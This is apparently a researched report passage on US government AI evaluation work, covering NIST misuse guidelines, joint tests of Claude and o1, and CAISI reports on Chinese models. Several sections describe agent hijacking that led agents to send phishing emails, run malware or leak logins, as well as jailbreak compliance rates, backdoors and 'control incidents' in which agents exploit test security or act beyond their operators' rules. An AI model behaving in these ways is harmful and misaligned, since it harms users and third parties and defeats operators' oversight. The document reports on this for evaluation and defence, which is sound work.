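The draft lists seven difficulties in measuring misuse. One is that a model's skill at one task may not carry over to a similar-looking task, so a model can appear dangerous on an inexpensive benchmark and then do poorly under realistic conditions. Another is that attackers may be limited by something other than the capability being tested. Someone who gets good advice on making a weapon still needs materials, equipment and a way to deliver it. Testers also cannot fully imitate attackers, who may have more time or rare expertise, and some realistic tests would be dangerous or unethical.

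US AISI recommended that developers begin with "threat profiles". Each profile identifies a type of attacker, the capability that attacker would use and the malicious task it would help with. Before building a model, developers estimate its capabilities from those of similar models. They then measure the capabilities directly or through safer tasks that need similar skills.

When a measurement would take a lot of resources, the draft suggests starting with a test that takes fewer and is easier than the dangerous task. If a model cannot find a security flaw in a short piece of code, it probably cannot find one in a large program. Finding a flaw in the short piece is much weaker evidence that it can do so in a large program, so the developer then moves to a more precise test. This reasoning works only if the testers have got the model to perform near its best, and the draft recommends that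 developers account for any gap between their own effort and an attacker's.

Under the standard for safeguards, a developer who claims that attackers are unlikely to succeed should show that a red team with adequate resources, independent of the developer, tried and failed. If the red team has less time or expertise than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by giving it extra access or an easier task. The developer should also state how long the result is meant to apply, because attackers learn from every method that becomes public.

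The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, thought the draft went beyond what anyone could yet measure. In its comments, the association asked the institute to give technical guidance where it existed and to label the other practices "aspirational". It also objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike.

### What the second draft changed

The institute released a revised draft on 15 January 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main additions, but a comparison of the two drafts shows further changes to the advice.

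| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Compare the model's help with the attacker's other resources | Same comparison, now called "marginal risk" and used throughout |
| Limits | Set a threshold of unacceptable risk for each threat profile | Match expected capabilities to suitable protective measures |
| Release | Release only where misuse risk is adequately managed | If the risk is not manageable, decide whether to change or delay the release |
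| Test methods | Recommendations in the main text | New appendix on types of test and what each can show |
| Risk areas | No separate guidance | New appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse |
| Audience | Mainly the original developers | Still mainly developers, with more for open models and other companies |

Marginal risk is the additional risk a model creates beyond what attackers can already do. Suppose novices complete 30 per cent of a task with an internet search and 35 per cent with a model. The model adds 5 percentage points, but reporting only the 35 per cent would make its contribution look much larger. A weakness of this approach is that the baseline rises with every new model, so a developer could release a dangerous model and argue that it adds little risk because a rival's model is just as dangerous.

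The weaker language on thresholds may matter more. US AISI's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) still recommends that companies consider their own risk tolerance, but no longer includes a separate practice of defining what they would find unacceptable. This gives developers more room to adapt the advice and outsiders less to check their decisions against. In October 2024, UK AISI had been moving in the opposite direction with its work on capability thresholds. The second draft also acknowledges that current science may not allow developers to fully meet every objective, which partly addresses SIIA's complaint.

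The appendix on measurement is the clearest account of what US AISI thought different tests could show. It covers six settings, from written questions to physical experiments, and distinguishes tests of a model acting alone from tests of a person using it. If novices can use a model to fix problems in laboratory procedures similar to those needed for a bioweapon, that is fairly direct evidence of a dangerous risk of misuse. But comparing two models on hacking challenges mainly shows which would be more useful to an attacker, so the tester needs other evidence to judge how dangerous either one is.

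For chemical and biological risks, the institute suggested that developers consider three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It expected government agencies to supply information that companies lack about real threats. Security agencies would therefore help decide what developers test.

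### The security agencies' role

By then the institute had a second presidential instruction, the National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024. US AISI notes in the second draft that the memorandum required it to issue guidance on how developers should test for and manage risks from dual-use models.

In November 2024 the institute also set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which brought in the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments to coordinate research and testing. The taskforce covered nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, a longer list than the three examples of risk in the American centre's current duties. The second Trump administration could therefore build on security work that the institute had started under Biden.

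### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. Their first published joint test was of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. Both institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published a full report on 19 November, the same week as the International Network's founding meeting in San Francisco.

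US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested capabilities in biology, cyber, and software and AI development, as well as safeguards. The institutes coordinated, but each ran its own tests. In cyber, for example, US AISI used Cybench, a public collection of challenges, while UK AISI also used its own private tasks. For comparison, they used the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, which were already available.

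Many of the tests ran the model as an agent. At each step, software sent the model its task, a list of tools and a record of what it had done. The model wrote out some reasoning and proposed an action, such as running a command. The software carried out the action in an isolated environment, added the result to the record and repeated the process until the agent finished or ran out of steps. Before running the full tests, staff tried this on a development set of tasks and corrected faults that were holding the model back.

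The published biology results come from US AISI alone, because UK AISI withheld its own. US AISI used part of LAB-Bench, a set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. It chose LAB-Bench because models already performed at or near expert level on many tests of textbook knowledge. Without tools, Claude scored well below human experts in every category tested except questions about tables in research papers. With tools, it did better than the experts and the other models on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

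The sequence questions show how much a result can depend on elicitation, because a tester who had not supplied tools would have ranked the model below the experts. The result still does not show that Claude could help someone make a weapon, because the questions covered ordinary research skills and did not require the model to plan or carry out an experiment.

### How the testers handled uncertainty

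The report includes several warnings about its own figures. For tasks where a user could easily check the result, the institutes used Pass@N, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in N attempts. Scores therefore tend to rise with N. If an agent has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

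The institutes also gave a standard error for each average, calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the scores across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. With 25 pass-or-fail tasks and a success rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so a small difference between two models could easily come from the choice of tasks. The standard error mainly reflects that choice and does not account for the possibility that the whole set measures the wrong thing.

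The comparisons between models may also have made the competitors look weaker than they were, because staff had tuned their agents to work well with the two Claude models. The institutes accepted this risk because they wanted a cautious estimate of whether the new Claude was much more capable than the models already available. They also gave each model the same number of attempts and messages, without adjusting for differences in price.

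Other limits probably led the tests to understate what the models could do. The institutes had access for only a short time, and the tests cost much less than paying a person to do the same work. Users with more time and money would probably find better ways to use the models and to get round their safeguards. The institutes therefore called their findings preliminary and warned readers not to treat them as a judgement on whether the models were safe to release.

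### The joint test of o1

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, on 18 December. It covered biology, cyber, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. According to NIST, staff again tested the model during a limited period before release and gave the developer their findings first.

The two reports therefore allow some comparison of capabilities, but they give no matching evidence on how well the two companies' protections worked. They also leave out much of the societal and psychological research that UK AISI was doing separately. The two institutes' programmes overlapped most in testing what models could do in areas related to national security.

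### What was unfinished in January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*. US AISI had published the second draft of its misuse guidelines five days earlier. It was waiting for comments on its new chemical and biological advice, which it had called "initial considerations". It had also just published a study of agent hijacking, in which attackers hide instructions in data that an agent reads.

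The joint testing programme was also incomplete. After the Claude test, both institutes had planned longer evaluations of models already in public use, which would have helped show whether results from a few weeks of testing matched the models' behaviour in practice. The revocation also removed the instruction that developers report red-team results based on NIST's guidance, before NIST had finished its guidelines on misuse.

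Three days later, Trump signed a new order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The order, as reproduced by CounselStack, required officials to identify any action taken under Biden's order that might conflict with the new policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so. This put the institute's earlier work under review but didn't automatically cancel it. When NIST updated its notice about the misuse guidelines on 4 February, it was still inviting comments until 15 March.

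## What did the US centre prioritise after it was re-established in June 2025?

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed US AISI as CAISI and gave it six duties. The centre continued to test American models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but most of the new duties concerned competition with other countries. CAISI would assess how capable foreign models were and whether they were safe to use, and it would later also help to spread American models.

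### The duties of June 2025

In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, but also that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) found this language somewhat contradictory and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, gave an advocacy group's view that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name.

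A comparison with the strategic vision of May 2024 gives some support to both views.

| Duty from June 2025 | Closest aim in the 2024 vision | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines on measuring and improving AI security, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Write evaluation guidelines and spread safety practices | "Security" in place of "safety" |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Test advanced models | A focus on "demonstrable risks" |
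| Assess American and adversary AI, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | None among the three goals | New |
| Assess security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | None among the three goals | New |
| Develop evaluation methods and run tests with other agencies | Coordinate technical research | Defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence bodies named as partners |
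| Guard against burdensome foreign regulation and ensure US dominance of international standards | Support cooperation between organisations working on AI safety | National advocacy in place of general cooperation |

The new list of duties has no separate duty to advance the science of AI safety, which was the first goal of the 2024 vision. It does cover much of the practical work, including the voluntary agreements with developers and the joint work with security agencies that US AISI had begun.

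Lutnick's examples of "demonstrable risks" were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He did not list the third danger in Biden's order, a model that evades human control. Testing only for demonstrable risks keeps a small staff from spending time on speculation. But demonstrating a risk depends partly on already having a test for it, so a centre that waits for a demonstration may be slow to build tests for new kinds of danger.

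A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a model receives a particular input, so testers who don't know that input are unlikely to find it with ordinary tests. Lutnick asked CAISI to assess the possibility of backdoors in adversaries' systems. Six months later, NIST's recruitment page *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* still listed the "feasibility of backdoor detection" as a research subject.

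CAISI continued to cooperate with other countries on measurement despite its duty to resist foreign regulation. It kept an agreement with UK AISI and remained in the International Network, and CAISI's publications include the Network's open questions on evaluation.

### What the AI Action Plan added

The White House released America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee, the plan has more than 90 recommended actions and names NIST in over 25 of them. CAISI itself counted seventeen taskings. NIST's evaluation work under the plan includes these tasks:

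- support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models
- build and update evaluations related to national security
- study frontier models from China for agreement with Communist Party talking points and censorship, and publish the results where appropriate
- publish guidelines and resources that help federal agencies run their own evaluations
- measure how much AI increases productivity at realistic tasks in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture

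The first item restored much of what Lutnick's list had left out, but as measurement rather than safety. The productivity item took the centre further from its original focus. US AISI had mainly studied how much a model could help an attacker, but the same kind of study can measure how much it helps a nurse or a programmer. By December 2025 CAISI was planning such uplift studies of productivity across a range of tasks, and field tests in which people would compare AI systems in their real work.

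The work on China made political content a subject for evaluation. CAISI's December plans included measuring "foreign political bias in models". A few months earlier, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. In March 2026 NIST still listed the revised version as future work.

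Helping other agencies run evaluations had a more immediate use. CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to help evaluate models during procurement for USAi, a federal service. Officials choosing a model need to know whether it works reliably on their agency's tasks, and they can learn little about that from testing whether it helps with weapons.

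### Five focus areas in March 2026

The slides of 27 March 2026 give CAISI's focus areas as follows:

- support the diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the US economy
- shape the international environment to support the adoption of US AI
- track strategic competition between the United States and China on AI
- support the secure deployment of US AI
- protect US AI from adversaries

The list mentions neither biological nor chemical weapons, and four of its five items are about American AI or its competition with China. But these focus areas describe what officials wanted the work to achieve, and are a poor guide to which tests staff were running. CAISI had not given up its earlier tests. The same slides describe evaluations of "dual-use capabilities in cyber, chemical, and biological domains", which CAISI coordinated with other agencies. They also describe tests of how well agents resist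 attack, rapid evaluations of Chinese models, and automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics.

Some of the goals did lead to new work. To encourage adoption, NIST and the White House science office organised online meetings about barriers to AI use in healthcare, finance and education. NIST hoped to use the answers to plan CAISI evaluation projects that would lower those barriers. To protect US AI, CAISI planned guidelines against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model. Distillation can let a competitor copy part of a model's ability without obtaining its weights.

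According to the slides, CAISI's agreements with leading AI companies gave it access to models after release as well as before, and it shared its results with the companies confidentially. The companies also waived their terms of service so that CAISI's staff could try to jailbreak the models.

Agreements with outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the research institute RAND and the data company Scale AI, could also give CAISI access to private benchmarks, which developers are less likely to have trained their models on. Some of the partners' proprietary data would help CAISI track how quickly AI was spreading, so the centre's work covered adoption as well as what models can do.

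### The open measurement questions

Keller and colleagues cite the Action Plan's instruction on measurement science as one reason for their list of open questions. They group the questions under three headings: whether a measurement is valid, how to interpret its results, and how to measure AI in real settings. Most of the questions apply equally to a test for bioweapons and a test of office work.

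**Validity.** One problem is how to separate a model's best or worst performance from its average reliability. Suppose two agents each score 10 per cent on a set of tasks. The consistent agent always solves the same tenth of them, while the erratic agent has a 10 per cent chance of solving any task on each attempt. If an attacker can try every task ten times, the erratic agent will solve about 65 per cent of them at least once, while the consistent agent will still solve 10 per cent. Testers can tell the agents apart only by running each task many times, which is slow when a single run takes hours.

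Keller and colleagues also ask how evaluators can tell how much of a test was in a model's training data. A model that has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions and can solve half of the rest will score 65 per cent, though it would score about 50 per cent on unfamiliar questions. Outside testers can rarely search the training data, and a search for exact matches would miss reworded or translated questions. Keeping the test secret reduces the problem but prevents other researchers from checking the questions for mistakes. The list therefore includes a separate question about the effects of publishing a benchmark.

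Other questions concern newer methods that examine a model's written reasoning or the numerical activity inside it. Testers might learn more from these than from the model's final answers, but nobody has settled when they are more reliable, because the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

**Interpretation.** CAISI also wants to know how a test comparing several models should differ from a test of one. Shared tools can favour the model that staff developed them on, as may have happened in the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Staff could instead tune the tools for each model, but the result would then depend on whether they put equal effort and skill into each. The choice matters a good deal to CAISI because its duties include comparing American systems with those of adversaries.

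Combining results from different tests is also hard. If one benchmark ranks a model above its rival and another reverses the order, the cause may be chance, a difference in settings or a real difference in what the tests measure. Keller and colleagues observe that reports often leave out details needed to judge a result's validity, so a reader may not be able to tell which explanation is right. Comparisons with people can also mislead. A diagnostic tool may be more accurate than the average doctor but add nothing when a doctor uses it, so a hospital would need to know both how the tool compares with doctors and whether it helps them.

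**Measurement in the field.** The list includes the question of how to measure a safeguard's real-world effects. A company can count the requests that a filter blocks, but it can't count everyone who gave up before asking, moved to another model or found the same information elsewhere. The standard way to measure an effect is a randomised experiment, but here that would mean removing a protection from some users to see whether they caused harm, which no responsible company would do for a serious danger. The most serious harms are also so rare that even a large study might record none.

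Researchers can more easily study whether AI improves people's ability to do realistic biological laboratory work, because they can substitute a harmless procedure for a dangerous one. But laboratory work is slow, so by the time a study ends, developers may have released better models than the one its participants used. Keller and colleagues also want better ways to include users, subject experts and the public in assessments. They say evaluators usually work without these groups.

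Another question on the list, how far results carry over from one task to another, goes back to US AISI's first draft on misuse.

### Guidance for evaluators

CAISI published several documents that cover parts of this list. On 30 January 2026, it introduced a draft called AI 800-2 in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft is for technical staff who run automated tests, and covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. CAISI acknowledged that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective and said it expected to write guidelines on other types of evaluation.

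AI 800-3 deals with statistics. According to NIST's summary, it recommends that evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing their results, so that others can inspect their assumptions.

AI 800-4 is about monitoring AI systems after release, which belongs under Keller and colleagues' third heading. It draws on practitioner workshops and a systematic literature review to identify current practices and difficulties, so it is more a survey of the field than a set of instructions. Monitoring can show what tests before release missed, because users bring tasks and combinations of tools that testers did not think to try.

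The AI Agent Standards Initiative has longer-term aims. It is meant to ensure that people can adopt agents with confidence, that agents act securely on behalf of their users, and that agents can work with other systems. The last two aims can conflict, since each additional system an agent connects to gives attackers another possible route to it. In related work, CAISI asked the public how to measure and improve agent security, received about 400 submissions, and planned guidelines on the subject.

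NIST's March 2026 overview of CAISI's guidelines does not mention AI 800-1, the guidelines on misuse that US AISI had left in draft. The overview covered recent and planned documents, so the omission is only weak evidence that the centre had dropped the misuse guidelines. The guidance CAISI highlighted was about how to run a good test or secure a system, whereas the misuse draft also advised developers on how to respond to a worrying result.

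### From CAISI to CAISSI

The centre's second change of name followed from the White House order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which replaced "artificial intelligence" in official usage. Under the order, the executive branch will not acknowledge the older terms, but agencies need not alter historical documents, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the next day. The centre's new name, CAISSI, was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

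AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. The order kept the existing legal definition of AI, so the centre's new name does not have that meaning. That could change, because the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and assess whether it should replace the definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

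CAISSI kept CAISI's six duties almost word for word. Its NIST page replaces "AI" with "SI" and refers to NIST staff in general instead of the Information Technology Laboratory, another part of the agency. This change of name is therefore much weaker evidence about priorities than the one in June 2025, which came with two duties that had no counterpart among the 2024 goals.

Several parts of the work have lasted through both changes. The centre is still part of NIST and still tests models under voluntary agreements. Testing has covered cyber, biology and chemistry throughout. CAISI was chairing the TRAINS taskforce in March 2026, and the taskforce had continued to expand as of May, according to an update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Joint testing with the British institute continued at least until summer 2026, when the two institutes published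 another exercise.

### What has appeared under the new name

CAISSI's first major publication was about accidents during testing. On 16 October it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. The document contains ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents.

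The three agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or contacts an outsider without permission could meet the definition, even if it never attacks a computer. The definition excludes agent hijacking, in which the actions result from an attacker's hidden instructions. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without causing one.

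This brought the American centre back to the loss of human control, which Lutnick's examples had left out. Unlike the wording in Biden's order, the new definition doesn't require deception, so it is easier to apply. Investigators have to establish what an agent did, but not that it meant to mislead anyone.

The agencies' most important advice for testers is to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the test's security. They recommend limiting an agent's access to systems and networks, and testing the controls with both people and AI before relying on them. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they also suggest planting "canaries", which reveal when an agent has gone beyond its limits, and want organisations to report incidents and near-misses voluntarily to CAISSI and the NSA. An agent that can reach only a few approved addresses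 is safer to test, but its environment is less like the open internet that an attacker would use. The agencies leave for future work how to score the severity of an incident and how to use AI for red teaming critical systems.

US AISI had published its study of agent hijacking in January 2025, so National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* overstates the document's novelty in calling it the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agentic AI. The work on incidents had also begun under CAISI's name. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May, quoted the Action Plan's call to include AI in the government's existing incident response plans. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that the practices draw on the centre's experience of running secure tests of frontier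 models.

NIST published its report on the workshop in November. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report also covers attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. Its topics for further work include monitoring and evidence collection, which both matter when investigators need to reconstruct what an agent did over thousands of steps.

On 28 October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported on DualChem, the first benchmark from one of the centre's partnerships. Scale AI designed it to help government agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry. Scale was already a CAISI partner in March, so this work also spanned the centre's change of name.

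On 24 November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), CAISSI asked for public comments on a draft about uplift studies. Sixteen days earlier, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) had reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Like the October practices, the draft gives guidance to people who run tests and does not report how any model performed.

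## How does the US centre evaluate Chinese models, and what do the results support?

As part of its duty to assess adversaries' AI, CAISI has published a series of reports on Chinese models, starting in September 2025. They give good evidence that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones, usually by several months. The evidence on security is more mixed, because a later Chinese model did much better than the early ones on some tests. None of the reports tested whether relying on foreign AI is dangerous in general, although the Commerce Secretary concluded from the first one that it is.

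### The first report, on DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model called R1 in January 2025. CAISI compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models, R1-0528 and V3.1, with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss was open-weight. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

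Thirteen of the benchmarks measured performance. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model, on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. The gap varied widely in scores that CAISI published later that year. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent and V3.1 scored 40 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, V3.1 was only about one point behind the leader. V3.1 also beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, by 54.8 per cent to 42.6 on a software engineering test, though gpt-oss did better on both cyber tests. V3.1 was therefore well behind the closed American models in some fields, but roughly level with gpt-oss.

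To compare costs, CAISI looked for an American model that performed about as well as V3.1 and calculated what each cost to run on the same benchmarks. The American model cost 35 per cent less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5-mini. Matching models by performance makes sense for a buyer, who cares more about the work a model can do than about its size. But it means that when NIST said DeepSeek lagged in both performance and cost, it was comparing DeepSeek with a different American model in each case.

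Two of the measures concerned security. In simulated workplaces, agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their data. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details. This ratio doesn't show how often the attacks worked, since rates of 12 and 1 per cent would produce the same ratio as 60 and 5 per cent. The jailbreak result is easier to interpret because it gives the rates. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Like UK AISI's test of criminal requests, this test measured only whether the models complied.

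CAISI also tested whether models repeated misleading claims made by the Chinese Communist Party, using 190 questions in English and Chinese, according to iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models did. The rates were fairly low, at least for V3.1. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

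The last measure was adoption. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. Downloads are a rough guide to use, because people may download a model several times without running it, and a company may serve thousands of customers from a single copy.

### What later reports added and dropped

CAISI published four more full reports by the end of July 2026, and no two of the five used the same set of measures.

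| Model | Published | Ability tests | Lag behind US models | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Sept 2025 | 13 benchmarks, including cyber, software, knowledge and maths | No figure in months | Cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Dec 2025 | 8 benchmarks in cyber, software, knowledge and maths | No figure in months | Political narratives, adoption |
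| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 9 benchmarks, with abstract reasoning added | About 8 months | Cost |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 9 benchmarks, with abstract reasoning dropped | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber | Hijacking, cyber and biology safeguards |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Exploit development and one cyber range | No figure in months | Whether safeguards blocked cyberattacks |

CAISI called **Kimi K2 Thinking**, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. That seems a little harsh, since it scored 50.5 per cent on one cyber benchmark, up from V3.1's 36.7, and had the highest score of any model on one of the maths tests. The political test now covered four languages. Its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in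 Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded the questions, so these figures are not comparable with those in the first report. Adoption was low. A month after release, the model had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same stage, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

CAISI's April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro reversed the earlier finding on cost. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was neither significantly worse nor significantly more expensive per token (the small units of text that models process) than V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. The comparison used only tasks that both models solved, so it excluded the cost of failed attempts.

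CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) brought back the security tests. It judged GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on the model. It withstood automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused to develop working attacks on software when the task had no obvious criminal purpose, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

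CAISI and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3 together, days after its release in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber capabilities. It uses ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

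The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to do so. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are little evidence of how Kimi K3 would perform against better-protected networks.

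Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, because it thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports a score of 84.5 per cent on the cyber benchmark CyberGym, just above the 83.8 per cent of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench. In its July report, CAISI had measured Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview at 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench, so a score of 54.4 in CAISI's own tests would be a large advance. But results from different testers are hard to compare. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24 per cent in the joint one. CAISI followed up on GLM-5.3, and its entry on the model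 is the latest on any Chinese model in NIST's November list.

### How CAISI turns scores into months

The lag estimates begin with item response theory, a method from exam statistics. It uses a record of which students answered which questions correctly to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, its chance of solving the task is

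p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model therefore has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts ability into a score similar to a chess rating, on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In the V4 Pro report, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of success (10^(460/400)). GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93 per cent of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time.

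To convert a gap in scores into months, CAISI plots the scores against release dates and finds when American models first reached the Chinese model's level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was closest overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber alone, it was closest to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of four months.

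A lag in months is easier to picture than a gap in points, but it depends on how fast the best American models are improving. If they gain 400 points a year, a Chinese model 200 points behind lags by six months. If they gain 800 points a year, the same gap is a lag of three months. The lag can therefore shrink without the Chinese model getting any closer in ability.

The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI gives each field equal weight, and its report on V4 Pro included abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro scored 46 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 63. CAISI left this field out of its GLM-5.2 report. The fall in the estimate from eight months to six may therefore be partly due to the change of tests, though GLM-5.2 may also have been closer to the American models than V4 Pro was.

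A single score hides differences between fields as well. The leading models all scored so high on the maths tests that the results barely distinguished them. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.1 per cent. A company choosing a model for software engineering would therefore draw different conclusions from the report than one choosing a model for school maths.

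### Comparing the estimates

UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones covers only cyber. Both open-weight models it tested were Chinese, so its results are still useful for checking CAISI's. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses a simpler method, finding a closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two releases.

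| Tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, all fields | 8 months | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | No figure in months | 4 months |
| UK AISI, 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| UK AISI, "The Last Ones" | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |

CAISI and UK AISI both found GLM-5.2's cyber ability comparable to Opus 4.6's, and they used largely different tasks, which makes the four-month figure more convincing. The gap was longer on the simulated network, where a model has to plan and keep going through many steps. UK AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it was poor at long tasks.

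V4 Pro did worse on the simulated network than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models in cyber even when it was new. V4 Pro therefore lagged the leading models on this test by more than the headline range of four to seven months. UK AISI thinks its tests may slightly underestimate the open-weight models because staff did not tune the set-up for them.

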